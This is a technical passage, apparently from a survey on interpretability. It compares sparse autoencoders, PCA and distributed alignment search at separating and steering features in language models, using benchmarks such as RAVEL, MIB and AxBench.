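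Most of the densest features came in pairs with nearly opposite directions. This is probably because an SAE's feature strengths cannot be negative, so it needs two directions to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, whereas PCA needs only one. Some of these quantities, such as the distance from the start of the sentence, are relevant to almost every token. Others relate to a word's part of speech or to how uncertain the next prediction is. PCA's assumptions fit these dense features better, although it would still mix any that are correlated.

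One group of dense features is a problem for any method that assigns a fixed meaning to a direction. In one text, a pair of opposite features in layer 12 seemed to distinguish facts about a casino from the search for a buyer; in another, it seemed to distinguish healthcare from a press conference. Sun and colleagues suggest that the direction marks which topic is current, whatever the topics are, but they could not rule out a general meaning that is hard to describe.

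### Limits of the encoder

An SAE can have the right feature directions and still compute the wrong feature strengths. In the 120-degree example, when two features were active, dot products with the codes gave each only half its true strength. Using weights that differ from the codes does not fix this, because no set of weights and offsets followed by a ReLU for each feature gives the right strengths both when each of the three features is active alone and when each pair is active together. Some of the variance that SAEs leave unexplained may therefore come from wrong strengths for features whose directions are already in the dictionary.

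### Unembedding matrices during training

The comparison also extends to a model's weights. *Learning to Read Out* fits sparse dictionaries to the unembedding matrices of four open language models, three Pythia models and OLMo-2-7B, at 32 checkpoints each. Each row of an unembedding matrix corresponds to one token. The dictionary gives each token one list of feature strengths that stays fixed throughout training, but gives each feature a separate direction at every checkpoint, so one can follow a feature as it grows, changes direction or fades.

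In Pythia-1B, the dictionary explained 86% of the variance with an average of 517 of its 24,576 features active per token. PCA, fitted separately to each checkpoint, would have needed about 1,360 to 1,660 of the 2,048 possible components to explain as much.

The comparison is biased towards the dictionary. The paper partly acknowledges this by saying that unequal budgets prevent a ranking of the methods. The dictionary has about one direction for every two tokens, given the 50,304 rows in Pythia-1B's unembedding matrix. Its accuracy was also measured on the rows used to fit it.

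PCA did better than the sparse dictionary at the start of OLMo-2-7B's training. From step 150 to step 3,000, 1,024 principal components explained more than 85% of the variance, the dictionary's overall figure. At steps 150 and 1,000, 512 components explained nearly all of it. PCA had fallen behind by step 4,000 and stayed behind for the rest of training.

A plausible explanation is that the matrix contained only a few strong factors at first. In Saxe and colleagues' theory, networks learn broad distinctions before narrow ones. Early in training, each next-token error also moves the rows of many tokens in the same direction. PCA suits this kind of structure, which has few dimensions and involves almost every token. Once the model has learned many distinctions that each concern only a small group of tokens, 1,024 components are no longer enough, and a sparse dictionary describes the matrix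 better.

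## Testing separation by changing one feature at a time

Sparse dictionaries reconstruct activation vectors better than principal components do, and their features are easier to label. Neither advantage shows that an analyst can change one feature without changing the others, which is the third sense of "separated". A label describes the texts on which a direction is active, but it doesn't show how changing that direction affects later layers. Good reconstruction is even weaker evidence, because principal components reconstruct the vectors equally well after a rotation that mixes the features.

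A direct test changes one feature while the model runs and checks that the model treats the others as before. The evaluative scales did poorly on this test, since steering a word towards "beautiful" also moved it towards "kind". But a word like "winter" has no exact correct score for kindness, so errors on these scales are hard to count. They are easier to count for facts about cities, which have definite answers.

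### Swapping one attribute of a city

*RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built from five types of entity: cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. Each type has four to six attributes. For cities, these are country, continent, language, time zone, latitude and longitude.

Suppose a method has picked out a subspace that is supposed to hold a city's country. The test then goes as follows:

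1. Run the model on a sentence about Tokyo and record the activation vector at the last token of the city's name.
2. Run the model on a prompt that asks for the country of Paris. At the same layer, replace the part of the Paris vector that lies in the subspace with the same part of the Tokyo vector.
3. Let the remaining layers run and record the next word.
4. Repeat the swap with prompts about the continent, language and other attributes of Paris.

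If the columns of P are orthonormal directions that span the subspace, the new vector is

h = h_Paris + PPᵀ(h_Tokyo − h_Paris)

The *Cause* score is the share of trials in which the target attribute takes Tokyo's value. The *Iso* score is the share in which the other attributes keep the values they had for Paris, and the overall score is the average of the two. Here is one possible outcome, with only two other attributes:

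| Attribute of Paris | Before the swap | Wanted after the swap | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | France | Japan | Japan |
| Continent | Europe | Europe | Asia |
| Language | French | French | French |

Cause is 1 and Iso is ½, so the overall score is 75%.

A method can score about 50% on this benchmark without separating any features. The benchmark mostly uses prompts that the model answers correctly, so leaving the vector unchanged gives a Cause of about 0 and an Iso of about 1. Replacing the entire vector should give a Cause of about 1 and an Iso of about 0, so the average is about 50% in both cases.

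The example also shows a problem with the benchmark, which counts the model's answer as an error even though it is reasonable, since a city in Japan is in Asia. The subspace may have contained the continent as well as the country, or later layers may have computed the continent from the new country. The score is the same in both cases. Using Berlin instead of Tokyo would avoid the contradiction, but then the right answer would be "Europe" whether or not the swap transferred the continent.

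### How distributed alignment search learns a subspace

Geiger and colleagues introduced distributed alignment search (DAS) in 2023. It starts with a few random orthonormal directions, performs the swap on many training pairs, and adjusts the directions by gradient descent to make the wanted answer more likely. The model's weights stay fixed. In the Paris example, the loss is −log P(Japan), where P is the probability after the swap.

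This loss does not penalize the subspace for also carrying over the language. Huang and colleagues therefore proposed a multi-task version, which trains directly for both parts of the RAVEL score by adding the average of −log P(original answer) over the attributes that should not change.

A swap of this kind can be exact only if the codes are suitably arranged. The codes for "is an animal" and "is plural" are 53 degrees apart. A swap meant to give "stone" the animacy of "dogs" but not its plurality should produce the vector for "dog", (1, 0), which has an animal strength of 1 and a plural strength of 0.

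| What the swap replaces | New vector | Animal strength | Plural strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part along the animal code, (1, 0) | (1.6, 0) | 1.6 | 0 |
| Part along the animal probe, (0.8, −0.6) | (0.64, −0.48) | 1 | −0.6 |
| Whole vector | (1.6, 0.8) | 1 | 1 |

No single direction gives (1, 0). Swapping along the animal code would be exactly right if the codes were orthogonal. But RAVEL scores only the model's most likely next word, and a strength of 1.6 might produce the same word as a strength of 1, so overlapping codes could still get a good score.

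### The scores in 2024

Huang and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 2 7B, using each method's best layer. Some tests used cities and other entities absent from the training data, and others used new wordings.

| Method | New entities | New wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole vector | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| PCA | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| SAE | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Linear adversarial probe | 48.8% | 50.9% |
| DAS | 56.5% | 57.3% |
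| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

For PCA and the SAE, a classifier trained on labelled examples chose which components to swap. The adversarial probe learns a subspace whose removal makes the attribute as hard as possible for a linear classifier to read. Its low score illustrates that a subspace where information can be read may not be the one where it can be changed.

PCA did no better than replacing the whole vector, and the SAE scored below the 50% expected from making no change. Only the methods trained on the effects of swaps scored clearly above 50%, though not by much. The SAE was small by current standards, with 16,384 directions trained on 100,000 sentences per entity type, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

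The pattern of errors is more informative than the averages. When Huang and colleagues swapped the continent subspace found by plain DAS, the time zone also changed in 62% of cases. The multi-task version of DAS mostly prevented such unintended changes, including changes of continent when only the country should change. So Llama 2 does not always infer the continent from the country, and it can be made to give contradictory answers.

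All five supervised methods had difficulty separating country from language and latitude from longitude. Logical links between attributes can't fully explain this, because a city's latitude does not determine its longitude. Separation also depends on the layer. The country subspace was much less entangled at layer 16 (Iso 0.8) than at layer 8 (Iso 0.5).

### Sparse autoencoders with a learned mask

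In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) evaluated more than 200 SAEs on eight measures, including a version of RAVEL. They chose which SAE features to swap by training a mask to raise Cause and Iso together, rather than by using a classifier.

Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, reports that a public SAE for Gemma 2 2B scores about 0.71 on this version. Karvonen and colleagues obtained 0.87 when they trained the directions as well as the mask, though they also trained for longer. More recently, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reports 0.72 for SAEs trained on whitened activations in one configuration, which does not close the gap.

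Matryoshka SAEs, which learn small general dictionaries nested inside larger ones, separated features best on RAVEL, though they were slightly worse at reconstruction than several other types. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that SAEs trained to preserve the model's predictions did so about as well as other SAEs but scored notably lower on RAVEL.

People usually find SAEs easiest to interpret when 20 to 200 features are active per token, but RAVEL scores were highest when more than 400 were active, so interpretability did not reliably predict separation either. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that a strict limit on active features forces several concepts into one feature.

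Another problem is feature absorption. Because every pig is a mammal, an SAE can represent a pig with one active feature instead of two by learning "pig" and "mammal except pig". Switching off the second feature doesn't affect the representation of pigs, even though that feature may look like a clean detector for mammals. In a typical case, a feature for words that start with S activates on 95% of them but not on an arbitrary 5%.

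The number of features involved can also be very large. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) used the same kind of mask to find features that control factual attributes, and selected 2,828 features in a TopK SAE and 12,900 in a ReLU SAE. Some of this is unavoidable, since "country" has many values and France and Japan may each have their own features, but the counts are still far higher than one direction per attribute.

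Chanin tested whether the benchmark is reliable. Over five runs on the same SAE, the overall RAVEL score had a standard deviation of only 0.001, although the Cause score alone was much noisier. In some settings, the scores on two other SAEBench measures of separation fell as the SAE received more training, and Chanin recommends dropping both measures. One removes features linked to gender from a classifier that has learned to confuse gender with profession, and the other checks whether removing one class's features harms only that class's probe. RAVEL passed Chanin's tests, but Chanin could not compare it with known features, because the artificial data used for that comparison have no language model to intervene on.

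### PCA and SAEs on equal terms

*MIB* (2025), a benchmark that includes the city questions from RAVEL, gives the fairest comparison between PCA and SAEs because it trains a mask in the same way over principal components, SAE features and the original coordinates of the activation vector. Half of the questions ask about the swapped attribute so, as before, leaving the activation vector unchanged scores about 50%, or more if the two cities share a value. The table shows results for the best layer of Gemma 2.

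| Method | Continent | Country | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 85% | 67% | 70% |
| Mask over original coordinates | 71% | 65% | 58% |
| Mask over principal components | 70% | 53% | 56% |
| Mask over SAE features | 72% | 56% | 59% |
| Whole vector | 62% | 57% | 56% |

The SAE scored only two or three points higher than PCA, despite being much more interpretable, and in Llama 3.1 the two were about equal. Neither was consistently better than the original coordinates of the residual stream, which have no special reason to be meaningful. This makes it doubtful that either method found the directions in which the model separates these attributes. DAS scored higher, which shows that better directions exist, at least for this purpose.

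### Detecting and steering 500 concepts

RAVEL covers a few attributes in detail, while *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tests 500 concepts, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, at two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For each concept, a language model wrote training texts that contained it, and supervised methods learned from 144 examples in total.

The benchmark tests detection and steering. Detection measures how well a direction distinguishes texts with the concept from texts without it. For steering, the experimenters add the direction while the model answers an unrelated request. Another language model then gives the answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for whether it contains the concept, how relevant it is to the request and how fluent it is. The answer's overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, but if any rating is zero, the overall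 score is zero.

| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| SAE feature with the concept's label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen with the training texts | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| First principal component | 0.652 | 0.105 |
| Direction trained for detection and steering | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |

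The linear probe has nearly the best detection score in the table but the worst steering score, which shows the difference between a probe and a code in practice. Using labelled texts to choose the SAE feature likewise greatly improved detection but did not improve steering.

This test put PCA at a disadvantage because Wu and colleagues computed its first component only from texts that contained the concept, after subtracting their average. Subtracting the average removes what the texts have in common and leaves their differences. However, using all the texts made no significant difference, so this choice alone doesn't explain PCA's low score.

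The SAE was also at a disadvantage because automatically written labels can be wrong. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched SAE features with tags people had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. With these labels, steering in Gemma 2 9B came close to the original score for LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but stayed below prompting. They kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags for each site, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well, whereas AxBench requires a good feature for each concept on a fixed list.

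Later papers report higher scores for trained methods than the 2025 results. LoRA originally scored about 0.64 on Gemma 2 2B, but *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) reports 0.914. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) trains interventions to imitate how a prompt changes the activations, and its best version scores higher than prompting.

These results don't directly measure separation, because AxBench doesn't check whether steering towards one concept brings in others. Its relevance and fluency ratings only detect general damage, which can be considerable. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) tested several methods on 50 concepts, requiring a minimum score on both ratings. With a minimum of 1.7, there was no concept on which every method passed, and higher minimums hurt the strongest steering methods most.

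### Activations outside the normal range

We can learn about a model from a successful intervention only if the altered vector resembles those the model normally processes. Swaps are more likely to meet this condition than arbitrary changes, because each part comes from a real text, but the combination may still be new. For example, a perfect RAVEL method should be able to produce a vector for a French-speaking city that is in both Japan and Europe, which has probably never occurred in the model's normal processing.

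*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention move vectors away from their natural distribution. This shift is harmless if it doesn't affect later layers, but misleading if it activates a mechanism that the model doesn't otherwise use for the task.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how the misleading case can arise. A two-dimensional example illustrates it. Suppose the first coordinate is 0 for Paris and 1 for Tokyo, but no later layer reads it. The second is 0 for both cities, but changing it would change the output. Replacing the whole Paris vector with the Tokyo vector adds (1, 0) and has no effect. Replacing only the part along (1, 1)/√2 adds (½, ½), which raises the second coordinate to ½ and changes the output. An analyst might conclude that this direction stores the country,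 although the model never uses it that way.

This went wrong because swapping the rest of the vector, the part along (1, −1)/√2, adds (½, −½), which pushes the output back by the same amount. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) proved in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, to a first approximation, the effects of orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have more effect than the whole only if the remainder has the opposite effect.

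DAS often finds such parts because its usual loss keeps falling as the effect grows. Tanyel and Ayvaz tested DAS on RAVEL's language questions in Llama 3.2 3B, at the last vector before the output. On all 100 test pairs, swapping one learned direction changed the output more than swapping the whole vector. Most of the excess disappeared when they trained DAS to match the whole vector's effect instead, so it comes mainly from the training objective. A strong effect is therefore not evidence that the representation separates features more cleanly.

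RAVEL can miss this problem because a large change and a moderate one can produce the same word. The multi-task loss penalises changes to other attributes, but not excessive changes to the target. Comparing each learned swap with a swap of the whole vector would check for the problem with little compute.

Some researchers also measure how far their interventions move the vectors. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the altered vectors had a cosine above 0.99 with the originals and nearly the same length, as natural variation would produce. That makes general disruption unlikely, but these measurements could still miss a small step in a normally unused direction. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out the underlying difficulty that in a real network nobody knows which interventions succeed for the right reason.

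### What supervision changes

DAS needs a named attribute, examples with known values, and a decision about which other attributes should stay the same. In return, it can isolate a known feature better than PCA or an SAE. But it searches a huge set of subspaces for one that gives the wanted answers, so success shows that such a subspace exists, not that the model's own computation is divided along it. A failure may tell us more. Multi-task DAS trains specifically to separate country from language, and if it can't, there may be no suitable linear subspace at that position. (The search could also have got stuck.)

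More flexible methods make success even harder to interpret. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that non-linear transformations of the vectors substantially improved scores in a competition based on MIB. A flexible enough transformation could do part of the task itself. Tanyel and Ayvaz cite a similar concern from Sutter and colleagues, who noticed that even a linear map sometimes scored higher than the network's own accuracy.

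Unsupervised methods don't need a list of features in advance, so they can find properties that nobody has thought to name. But they may divide the vectors in the wrong places. An SAE might learn one feature for Paris that carries its country, continent and language together, and then no mask over whole features can separate the three.

The SAE scores on RAVEL are not purely unsupervised, because the mask learns from the target answers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives an idea of how much this matters. Fully trained SAEs scored 0.72 to 0.74, and SAEs still scored 0.63 when the encoder, which computes feature strengths, kept its random starting values and only the rest was trained. An SAE can therefore get much of the score without learning which features are present in a text.

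Directions may also be the wrong units of analysis. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) divides activation space, without using labels, into regions that each have their own centre and local directions. This method, with a mask to select among them, beat PCA and SAEs by 3 to 16 points on the RAVEL questions in MIB. The centres alone did about as well as the full method, so the region a city's vector occupies may carry much of the information about the city's continent or language.
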